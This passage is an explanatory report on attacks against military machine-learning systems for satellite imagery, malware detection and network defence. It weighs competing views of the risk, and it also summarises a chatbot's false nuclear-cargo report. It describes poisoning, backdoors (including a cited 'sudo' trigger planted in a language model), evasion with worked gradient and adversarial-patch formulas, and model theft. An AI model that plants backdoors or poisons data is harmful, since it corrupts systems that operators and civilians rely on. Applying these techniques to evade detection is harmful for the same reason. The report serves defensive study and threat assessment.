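# Protecting military machine learning from attack in satellite imagery, malware detection and network defence

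## Three defence uses of machine learning and how each can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning model gets its rules from examples. An opponent can therefore tamper with the examples or search for inputs on which the learned rules fail, two openings that ordinary software lacks. Such attacks predate the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 and a generator of computer-worm signatures that others corrupted in 2006. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for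 neural networks.

Alhajjar (2022) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, that machine learning techniques were not designed to compete with intelligent opponents. Militaries find these techniques most attractive in contested areas because those are the riskiest places to send soldiers, but the other side also has the most control over the surroundings there.

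### Three cases

An analyst might have to report each morning how many aircraft are on a foreign airfield. A satellite photographs the field, a ground station turns the sensor readings into an image, software cuts the image into tiles, and a model draws a box with a confidence score around each aircraft. The analyst reads off the count and perhaps checks a few boxes by eye. F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, which reports a study of April 2021, describes a similar civilian system, in which a model counts cars in satellite images of a car park so that business analysts can estimate a shop's sales.

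A military headquarters can use machine learning to screen email attachments for malware. Before anyone can open an attachment, software measures many properties of the file, such as its size, the system functions it calls and the text inside it. A model turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and the mail server quarantines any file that scores above a threshold such as 0.9.

For every connection on the same headquarters' network, a sensor records which machine contacted which, when, for how long and how much data they exchanged. A model stores a description of each machine's usual behaviour. One night, a server that normally exchanges small messages with two neighbours sends three gigabytes to an address outside the network, and the model flags the transfer for an operator.

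The file scorer and the traffic monitor both exist to detect attacks, so "attack detection" has two meanings in this field that are easily confused. The task model is the model that does the defence job, whether that is finding aircraft, malicious files or intruders. An attack detector is a mechanism that flags attempts to manipulate the task model. If a malware author alters a file until the task model gives it a low score, the task model has failed to detect a cyber-attack. The separate question in protecting these systems is whether anything flags the manipulation that produced the low score.

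### How the models learn

The aircraft finder and the file scorer are classifiers trained by supervised learning, which means that they learn from labelled examples. The aircraft finder learns from old images on which people have drawn boxes around aircraft, and the file scorer learns from files already labelled "malicious" or "harmless". Each model is essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software runs the formula on an example, compares the output with the label, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the weights define a boundary between the classes, and the model classifies a new input according to which side of the boundary it falls on.

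The traffic monitor is an anomaly detector, which learns without labels. It receives a stretch of recorded traffic, on the assumption that nearly all of it is innocent, and fits a baseline to it. Suppose the server in the example sends on average 40 megabytes a night, with a typical spread of 10, and the detector raises an alarm at four spreads above the average. Then 80 megabytes is the limit, and three gigabytes stands out at once. (The pairing of uses with methods is not strict. Many network detectors are classifiers that learned from labelled traffic, and some malware tools group files without labels.)

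Thresholds are hard to set in both malware detection and network defence. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with ten million daily connections. Operators therefore need very low rates of both false alarms and misses. Vassilev and colleagues note that trying to meet all such demands at once makes the models more susceptible to attack.

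### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and theft

Developers collect and label data, train a model on it, and then deploy the model on new inputs. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by whether they occur during training or after deployment.

Poisoning comes early on this path, when the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns to make it worse overall or wrong about a few chosen inputs. In the traffic example, an intruder could raise the server's nightly volume in small steps over several weeks. If the detector relearns its baseline from that period and finds an average of 70 megabytes with a spread of 20, the alarm limit rises from 80 to 150. Detectors of attacks on industrial control systems have this weakness, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because their owners often retrain them on data from live operation to keep up with gradual changes in the plant.

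In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies only the training examples, and the victim's own process labels them. F-Secure describes an example using overhead images. Annotators label a picture at full size, but the software shrinks it before training. An attacker who knows the shrinking method can alter the few pixels that survive it, so that a full car park looks half empty in the small version while the label still gives the full count.

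The difficulty of poisoning depends largely on where the training data come from. F-Secure rates the attack on its car counter as easy, since the counter learns partly from public images and the attacker need only publish the doctored ones and wait. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, and the documented cases they list all hit systems that their owners kept updating from outside material. In one case, which involved a threat-intelligence service, somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform and caused that family to be misclassified. A force that trains only on pictures from its own satellites can't be poisoned through public images, though it may be exposed in another way if it starts from a pre-trained model that a stranger published.

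A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that a chosen trigger sets off. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoor attacks that use poisoning are unusual in that the attacker must act twice, once to plant the trigger in training and again to present it in use. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a backdoor as code that the attacker adds to the model, whereas the NIST taxonomy also covers backdoors that arise purely from bad data. The difference matters because a code review will not find a backdoor that the model learned from its training data. Some writers call backdoors "trojans", a term that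 can be confused with trojan malware.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without interfering with the training itself. The changed input is called an adversarial example. If the change is a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image model fail, the pattern is called an adversarial patch.

Model theft, which the NIST taxonomy calls model extraction, also happens after deployment. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the answers and builds an imitation from them. Research cited in the taxonomy found that an exact copy is impossible, but a model that performs about as well on the same task is often enough for the attacker. Theft is often a step towards evasion, because the attacker can practise on the copy in private. Brink and colleagues give the example of a model that helps a drone identify enemy positions. The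 taxonomy classifies theft as a breach of privacy, along with attacks that reveal what was in the training data. Those attacks could matter to an intelligence service whose image archive is secret.

The table gives an illustration of each attack for each use.

| Attack and stage | Aircraft in images | Files | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (data collection, training) | Doctored images enter a public collection | The author uploads misleading files to a sharing platform | The intruder raises the baseline step by step |
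| Backdoor (training, then use) | A supplier's model ignores aircraft with a certain wing marking | Files with a certain string always score low | Connections with a certain rhythm never raise an alarm |
| Evasion (use) | Ground crew paint or cover the aircraft | The author alters the file until the score drops | The intruder splits one large transfer into many small ones |
| Model theft (use) | An opponent obtains the model's answers for known images and trains a copy | The author obtains the product and scores thousands of files | An intruder learns which actions draw a response |

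### What a threat model contains

The danger of each of these attacks depends on who the attacker is and what means they have. A threat model specifies both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defences, lists a realistic threat model as its first recommendation, because a claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning without one.

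A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and constraints. The goal may be to make a system useless, to force particular errors, or to extract information. Knowledge ranges from everything about the model (a white-box attack) to nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees (a black-box attack). The attacker may have access to the training data, labels, model weights, source code or inputs in use, or only to a channel for sending queries. The constraints are the money, time and skill the attack requires, the risk of discovery, and what the attacker gives up by making the change.

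In one possible threat model for the airfield, the opponent wants to keep six bombers from being counted for a week. It knows roughly how sharp the images are and when the satellite passes, but not which model processes them. It can alter the tarmac and the aircraft but cannot directly alter the image. It can afford paint and tarpaulins, though it may be unwilling to ground the bombers while the paint dries.

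The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, but not by cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) assesses whether hardening a model is worth the cost for each combination of attack type and attacker knowledge. In some combinations it is not, because the attacker can achieve the same goal without attacking the model.

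Some field evidence supports this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by academic and industry researchers who, under the motto "Real attackers don't compute gradients", could find no real attacker who crafted inputs mathematically. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing the changes mathematically. So evasion does occur, by crude means, but it's less clear how far this applies to war. Criminals pick the cheapest method that makes them money, while Alhajjar argues that a military opponent has the time and ability to build more elaborate attacks.

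### The gradient, with numbers

What would such an attacker compute? Changes at random mostly cancel out. The gradient shows which changes do not: for each number in the input, it gives the direction and the rate at which some quantity moves when that number rises a little. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the cost falls. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and adjust the input so that the cost rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one step:

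x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the training loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇ₓ J, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and ε is how much each number in the input changes.

Suppose a toy model takes four pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, adds the results, subtracts 0.5, and reports an aircraft if the total is above zero. The total is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the model reports an aircraft. The loss rises as the total falls, so the formula subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative one. With ε = 0.05, the pixels become 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35. The new total is 1.1 − 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model no longer reports an aircraft.

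A change of 0.05 might still be visible. But the score shifts by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, and images have many inputs. Suppose a tile has 100 by 100 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each pixel changes by one grey level out of 255, which no human would see. The score moves by 0.0039 × 0.01 × 10,000, or about 0.39, nearly twice the margin in the toy case. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.004.

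Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The ε was 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a noticeable change, but people could still read the digits. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change a much larger network's classification of a photograph.

They took this as evidence that neural networks fail because they behave too much like the toy model, adding up many small effects linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear between an image and its attacked version than in random directions, the opposite of what the theory assumes. The method still works, and stronger successors repeat the step many times.

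### Numbers and the objects behind them

These steps change only a list of numbers, but an attacker in the field has to change an aircraft, a file or a network connection in a way that produces the intended numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the list of numbers the feature space and the real objects the problem space. Software can always turn an object into numbers, but the reverse is difficult. The change indicated by a gradient may be 2.6 more system functions and a smaller file, and no such file exists. If the malware author adds three functions, the file grows and other numbers change unintentionally. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

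They also set out four conditions for an altered object. The attacker must be able to make the change. The object must still serve its purpose, which is a strict requirement for a working program, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any filtering or cleaning before the object reaches the model.

Brink and colleagues point out that computers communicate by protocols, so an attack that breaks the protocol doesn't arrive, whereas a picture with a slightly altered pixel is still a valid picture. Quantities in traffic also depend on one another. For example, the number of packets in a connection sets a minimum number of bytes, because every packet has a header. Two studies cited in the NIST taxonomy found that attack methods designed for images produced impossible inputs when applied directly to such data.

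Images are easy to attack for someone who can edit the file, because the model's input is the pixel values themselves and the gradient can be used to change them directly. An attacker on the ground cannot edit the file and has to alter the scene instead. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground (the ground sample distance), a 15-metre fighter aircraft is 30 pixels long, and changing a chosen pixel by one level means repainting a half-metre square in a slightly different shade. Variations in sun angle, haze and the satellite's position would swamp that difference. Physical attacks therefore rely on bold patterns that keep working across many viewing conditions but are easier for a person to notice.

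The gap between numbers and objects makes attacks harder but not impossible. An attacker can start from changes that are possible and keep those that move the score in the desired direction, rather than compute an ideal list of numbers and look for an object to match. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android apps, taking a few minutes per app.

An attacker's options depend largely on how much of the model's input the attacker controls. In satellite imagery, the observed party controls what stands on the tarmac, how it is covered and when it is there. It does not control the sensor or the pixels unless it also gains access to the chain that delivers the images. A malware author writes the entire file. A network intruder generates only part of the traffic, and the rest comes from ordinary users and machines whose behaviour the intruder cannot dictate or fully see.

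## Three views of what most needs protecting

Control over the input doesn't show how dangerous attacks on military models are, because an opponent who controls everything on an airfield may still prefer a tarpaulin to a pattern computed to fool the model. Published opinion falls roughly into three camps. Some writers regard manipulated inputs as a serious military threat. Sceptics think such attacks take a lot of resources and are fragile, and they expect an opponent to use ordinary deception or hacking instead. Others worry most about the data and ready-made models that developers take in from outside.

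The choice between these views affects how a defence ministry spends its money. If manipulated inputs are the main danger, it should pay for more robust models and for attack detectors. The sceptics would rather fund network security, additional sensors and the ability to replace a failing model quickly. Those most worried about the supply chain would first check where each dataset came from. Several of the organisations below hold parts of more than one view.

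### Manipulated inputs as a military threat

A model that detects military aircraft in satellite images gets its inputs from the people who most want it to fail, unlike a shop's car counter, which gets them from drivers who don't care whether it works. Those adversaries gain most if nobody notices the failure. The owner of a radar station knows at once when a missile destroys it, but when a model finds no bombers on an airfield that holds six, the result looks exactly like an accurate result for an empty airfield. Staff officers will plan with that result and may not learn of the mistake until the bombers take off.

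RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written by the policy institute's European branch for the UK Foreign Office, applies the concern to relations between states. It argues that attacks on AI in the armed forces or in critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, which roughly means a situation in which no rival sees an advantage in striking first or in escalating a crisis. It also examines the effects of such attacks on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution.

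A threat to retaliate loses credibility if the opponent believes it can blind the software that finds the targets. A government that discovers tampering in its early-warning system during a crisis may interpret it as the start of an attack. If nobody can establish who tampered with the system, or whether anybody did, the government may blame the wrong state, and its officers may stop believing outputs that are correct.

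According to RAND Europe, research on AI and strategy mostly covers what working systems will do for their owners, and little of it covers what happens when an opponent disrupts them. Proposals for governing military AI therefore rarely address this risk, although the consequences of interference will grow as commanders rely more on these systems. The argument is about how much harm a successful attack would do, so it holds even if such attacks are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common or easy.

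CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), an opinion article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compared military AI with automated share trading. Trading programs had reacted to one another in runaway loops and caused sudden "flash crashes", and the markets then adopted rules to limit the damage. The article raised the possibility of similar instability among defence systems, which have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can suspend trading.

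A 2024 commentary by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, argued that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one. It added that making a system more resistant to failure often makes it perform worse, and that fixing one weakness may open another. The Forge, an Australian Defence website, similarly holds that military AI will depend on protection from manipulation as well as on advanced algorithms.

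The comparison of costs is weaker than it looks. An opponent who wants to hide six bombers compares the cost of an attack with the cost of other ways to hide them, not with the cost of building the aircraft finder. Some of those other ways are very cheap.

Jingjie He, a specialist in satellite monitoring, discusses threats to AI-powered analysis of satellite images in *The emerging AI battlespace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The article cites research on patches that hide objects from aerial detectors, backdoors in networks trained on satellite images, and model theft. It also cites news reports of electromagnetic interference over Crimea, a form of disruption that requires no knowledge of any model.

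### Ordinary deception and ordinary hacking

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case for the sceptics. It also came from RAND, which has therefore published on both sides. Zhang and colleagues asked how many adversarial attacks would work in an operation. Researchers had written thousands of papers on such attacks and defences against them between 2013 and 2020, which could give the impression that most US military AI was in constant peril.

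They imagined a near-future contest in which Blue searches for a valuable asset that Red wants to hide. Blue has cameras, synthetic aperture radar (radar imaging from a moving sensor, which works at night and through cloud) and receivers that intercept signals. Its analysts can look at only a small part of what these collect, so models search the material, another program combines the results, and people check what the models find.

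Zhang and colleagues allow Red only physical means of attack, such as putting paint, stickers or reflective surfaces on the asset, or altering the signals that Blue's receivers record. They exclude direct edits to Blue's data, which many published attacks assume are possible, because Red would first have to break into Blue's network and could then do far more damage than altering pixels.

The reasoning about intruders is open to challenge. Zhang and colleagues note that someone inside the network could alter data subtly and keep their access. An intruder who wipes a server reveals the intrusion, and an intelligence service might well prefer months of slightly wrong aircraft counts to one day of disruption. The argument does establish that ordinary network security comes first, since it blocks both destructive and subtle attacks.

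Physical attacks have their own difficulties, because Red must learn something about Blue's models, compute a pattern, produce it at full size and hope that it works from the air. The study included drone flights over printed patches and attacks on models for radar images and intercepted signals. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that older methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Netting or a hangar roof, for example, works regardless of which model Blue has installed.

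Using several sensors makes Red's task even harder. Suppose a painted pattern hides the asset from the camera model 90% of the time, while the radar model, which the paint does not affect, misses it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent and Blue follows up a report from either sensor, Red escapes notice in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of passes. The drawback is that Blue must also investigate false alarms from both models.

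The study covers only hiding. Zhang and colleagues note that Red could also use decoys to trigger false reports until Blue's analysts are overwhelmed or give up on the system, but they leave this for later work. They also exclude digital attacks, so their finding does not support a general claim that attacks on military AI don't matter.

### The comparison with electronic warfare

The sceptics accept that the models are fragile. Zhang and colleagues expect military AI to fail in war, probably often, and they cite the Second World War as an example of armed forces coping with fragile technology. Each side introduced radio and radar devices, the other found ways to defeat them, and new devices followed. The study concludes that speed was important, because a force had to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it, and issue a replacement.

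They apply this to AI through the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a model of combat decisions. Once someone has detected an attack, developing a software fix and new procedures takes days to weeks. Installing the software then takes hours, and retraining personnel takes weeks. They consider updating a model against one specific attack often trivial once the attack has been discovered. Red would have to compute a new pattern and repaint its vehicles, which probably takes longer than sending out a software update.

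On this reasoning, a fragile model can be worth fielding, as fragile radar was, if its owner can replace it quickly. The analogy fits less well when it comes to noticing an attack. A radar operator whose screen filled with noise knew something was wrong, but an analyst whose model has been fooled into missing bombers has no such clue.

Replacement also has drawbacks. Under one proposal in the study, Blue would split its training data into several parts, train a separate model on each, deploy one and keep the others in reserve. If Red stole the model in use, Blue would swap in another, making Red's detailed knowledge much less useful. But with 10,000 labelled images and five models, each model would learn from only 2,000. Zhang and colleagues found that the weaker models were more vulnerable to attack, and judged the method generally more harmful than protective unless data are unlimited.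 The European Leadership Network described a trade-off between resistance and performance, but this defence reduces both.

### Are the vulnerabilities new?

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published in March 2026, concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from the cyber risks militaries already face. The Washington think tank prepared the report with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, using interviews, a closed workshop and scenario exercises.

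An opponent can steal model weights by espionage, poison training data, blind or spoof sensors, cut data links, or bomb the data centre, so the threat comes from special forces and missile units as well as programmers. The Atlantic Council judges that people remain more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because phishing and manipulation work on them and because they lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines. In one of its scenarios, disciplined security habits and a resilient power supply are enough to keep the risks manageable.

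To a commander, the vulnerabilities may not seem new, because poisoned training data resemble planted intelligence and a pattern that hides an aircraft from a model resembles camouflage. An engineer looking more closely would see that they differ from a conventional software flaw, which a programmer can find in the code and correct. The toy model in the previous section had no faulty line of code, yet it failed to detect the aircraft after four small changes in brightness. Good security habits would help keep the model's weights secret but would not stop an adversary from painting a pattern on the real aircraft.

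The Atlantic Council also shares much of the more worried camp's view of the consequences, accepting that once commanders depend on AI, interference with it could impair NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure. It is less worried than RAND Europe about escalation. It expects the response to an attack to depend on the physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI played a part, but adds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. These conclusions rest on expert judgement about imagined crises, as most writing on AI and escalation currently must.

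### The supply of data and models

*The Data Is the Target*, a 2026 essay from Homeland Security Newswire, is about decision-support systems, which gather information from many sources and help officers interpret it or choose a course of action. The US military has used one, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the war with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting others. Such a system could take in an aircraft count from a satellite image, so an error in the aircraft finder could affect more than the analyst's morning report.

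Some of the information comes from sensors and agents that the armed forces control. But the systems generally work better with more data, which encourages their owners to add commercial and open-source material, and each added source gives an opponent another place to insert false material. AI has made such material, including synthetic images and forged documents, cheaper to produce. The essay warns that the damage may spread well beyond the intended target, because civilians use some of the same data. A state that only wanted to mislead a targeting system might cause economic losses or civilian deaths, and possibly escalation.

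The essay covers both the data a system learns from and the data it analyses in use. Corrupting the training data is poisoning. A forged document that a trained system reads is a manipulated input, like a painted aircraft, except that the forger can publish it from a desk and wait for the victim to collect it. The supply argument is therefore partly about which manipulated inputs are easiest to deliver.

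In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners issued guidance on AI data security. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the guidance treats data as a critical part of the AI supply chain that affects every phase of a system's life. It advises organisations to verify where data came from when they collect it, and to run quality controls.

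Such checks would catch a doctored image from an unknown uploader, but not an unaltered photograph of a scene the adversary has staged. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles appear in the images used to train a target-identification model. If the adversary does this by repainting real vehicles, a force that trains only on its own satellite images will collect the misleading examples itself, and every provenance record will be correct. The method is limited because the adversary would have to keep up the disguise for as long as the force is collecting images.

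Commercial language models are much more exposed to tampering, because they learn partly from public text. The Pentagon offers its staff several through a platform called GenAI.mil. ExecutiveGov also describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited sites associated with the network. This is better evidence than a laboratory attack that somebody is already trying to influence what models produce, although the aim was to spread propaganda rather than to hide a vehicle or an intruder.

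Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from an institute at the US military academy at West Point, goes further and argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of adversaries' AI systems. It says that doing so could bring a decisive advantage. Poisoning therefore has advocates as a weapon of war, though the post doesn't show that such an operation would succeed. Another of the institute's posts, *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, points out that biased or incomplete data can distort decisions just as adversarial data can, so the harm doesn't require an enemy.

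### The Chinese ship

*The Data Is the Target* uses a recent incident to illustrate the danger of mixing sources. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

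The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a fuller account of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report and sent it out. One source called the report "entirely false". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the error.

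This was an error, not an attack. None of CNN's sources suggested that an opponent had tampered with the chatbot or its data, so the case is not evidence that anyone has corrupted a military system. *The Data Is the Target* describes the supposed components as bound for Iran, but CNN did not report the ship's destination. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the underlying intelligence originated answered its questions.

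The case does show how far a false output can spread before anyone checks it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who say US agencies have no common standard for verifying what these tools produce. The Indian Express reports that sources told CNN similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community and that analysts were under pressure to work faster. Such checks will matter more as use widens, since a January 2026 Pentagon strategy calls for giving AI models to all three million of the department's personnel.

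Someone could cause a similar incident deliberately by falsifying a ship's manifest, since people outside the military write them. But the incident also supports the sceptics' view. US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because an analyst passed on a wrong answer, and no poisoned data or computed pattern was involved. It was also a false alarm, a type of failure that Zhang and colleagues left out of their study of how to hide an asset.

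### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on four matters of fact, and the answers may differ between images, files and network traffic.

One question is whether a manipulation survives the route to the model. Paint on an aircraft reaches the model through haze, a lens and several stages of image processing, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a major obstacle. A malicious file arrives exactly as its author wrote it, because it would not run otherwise, so the sceptics' best argument about cameras hardly applies to malware detection on a mail server. Supply attacks also largely avoid the obstacle when the victim downloads the material as the attacker published it.

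The camps also differ on how much the attacker must know. Zhang and colleagues list high knowledge requirements among the reasons not to be alarmed, but their own experiment only partly supports this. They trained a simple model to sort small photographs into the ten categories of a standard test collection, and it reached 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues, under five assumptions about what Red knew. In every case except the white-box one, Red computed the attack on a stand-in model and relied on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another.

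| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Knowing nothing about Blue's model weakened Red's attack by only ten percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues also blurred the stand-in's training images, to imitate a Red with different sensors, Blue's accuracy rose from 18% to just 20%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. They acknowledge that even the black-box result is enough to disrupt Blue, but caution that a small model on a simple dataset may not represent military systems. Red also delivered the attacks digitally, so they were not tested with physical paint or in real weather. Most of the work for an attacker without inside knowledge is collecting and labelling data for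 the stand-in, which a state can do more easily than a criminal.

People who think the supply chain most needs protecting worry mainly that someone could corrupt training without being noticed. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size. When the trigger word "sudo" appeared, the model produced gibberish. The site also cites research in which poisoning 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11%. An ordinary test could reveal a loss of that size, but a backdoored model behaves correctly until the trigger appears, so the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme, TrojAI, to find such models. The figure of 250 means less for a model that learns to find aircraft from a guarded archive,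 because an attacker must still get the poisoned examples into the archive.

The last concern is whether anyone can detect an attack in time. Zhang and colleagues estimate the duration of every other step of their loop in hours, days or weeks, but they call the time needed to detect an attack "highly variable" and say it depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks, or on statistical alerts. The Atlantic Council adds that complex systems also fail on their own, so an operator may be unable to tell interference from a fault.

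In Blue's system, people review only what the models report, so a hidden asset never reaches a reviewer. Suppose the satellite passes once a day, the attack works every time, and all six bombers stand within one image tile. If analysts also check a random 1% of the tiles in which the aircraft finder found nothing after each pass, they have about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99⁷) of seeing the bombers within a week. For an even chance, they would have to check more than 9% of those tiles. A software update that arrives on the eighth day is too late to stop an opponent who needs only that week.

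## Can objects on the ground be hidden from satellite image analysis?

Sceptics expect a painted pattern to lose most of its effect before the image reaches the aircraft detection software. Researchers have measured parts of this loss by printing patterns, putting them on cars and photographing them from drones and tall buildings.

Armed forces already use software to detect objects in aerial and satellite images. The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that applied machine learning to drone video. Press reports on the war with Iran describe the use of satellite-image analysis by the Chinese company MizarVision. Armed forces have little reason to publish how often such software misses a target, so most public evidence concerns civilian cars, open datasets and detectors that anyone can download.

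### The data behind an aircraft finder

A model that finds a particular type of bomber needs labelled pictures of it, and only a few dozen of that type may exist. The pictures must also cover snow and summer grass, low and high sun, vertical and slanted views, and every sensor whose images the model will process. Researchers without access to classified archives use public collections instead. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency assembled one of these, xView, from satellite images at 30 cm per pixel. Its labels cover 60 classes of object, including cargo planes, trucks and buildings. Another, Cars Overhead With Context, has images taken from aircraft at 15 cm per pixel, with labels only for vehicles.

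Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, trained the same kind of detector on the car images, on xView and on drone pictures of a single Humvee. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects, boxes them more accurately and makes fewer false detections. The detector scored 0.71 on the Humvee, 0.45 on the cars and 0.05 on xView. Even the winner of the official xView competition scored only 0.28, partly because a model must distinguish 60 classes. When the RAND team later filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, the xView model labelled it as a haul truck or a building.

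Weather and changes in light can also make a detector much less accurate without any attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated snow, rain, fog and changes in light to pictures of a street. Their car detector's mean average precision fell from 56% to 34% before they added any patches. An analyst who counts fewer vehicles than expected may therefore be seeing the effect of these conditions rather than an attack.

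### How software computes a patch

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked YOLOv3, a widely used 2018 detector that they had trained to find cars from above. YOLOv3 proposes many boxes and gives each an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. The attacker tries to push the highest score below the detection threshold, which was 0.5 in this study.

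The software starts with a patch of random colours, pastes it onto the cars in several hundred photographs and runs the detector. It then follows the gradient to shift the colours slightly so that a loss falls, and repeats. The loss is

L(P) = max(S) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here P is the patch and max(S) is the highest objectness score in the image. NPS, the non-printability score, grows as the colours move away from those a printer can reproduce. TV, or total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth patches. The weights δ and γ set how much these two terms count. Some smoothness helps the attacker even on screen. When Woo and Lee left out the TV term, their patch cut objectness by 33%, compared with 81% at a moderate setting. At a very high setting, the patch became a nearly uniform colour and cut objectness by 47%.

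Each time the software pastes the patch, it randomly changes its size, angle, brightness and contrast. A pattern that works at only one size does badly on average, so the process favours patterns that still work under some variation. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

Du and colleagues gave their attacker two large advantages. The attacker had full access to the model (a white-box attack), and the training photographs showed the same street and car park, from the same heights, as the later tests. Someone trying to hide objects from a foreign reconnaissance satellite would rarely have the analyst's model or images.

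### What the printer and the camera remove

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera restricted their adversarial patch during optimisation to colours that a particular printer could produce, a size that fits on one flat panel of a vehicle, and details that an overhead camera could record.

To find the printable colours, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the ones requested. Restricting the patch to printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six conventional segmentation models, which label each pixel as vehicle or background, and weaker on two of four detectors, which draw boxes around objects. They tested whether the muted palette or the small number of inks explained these results, and found that neither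 did.

Distance is a more serious obstacle. The study expresses it with a formula for the number of printed cells that fall within one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

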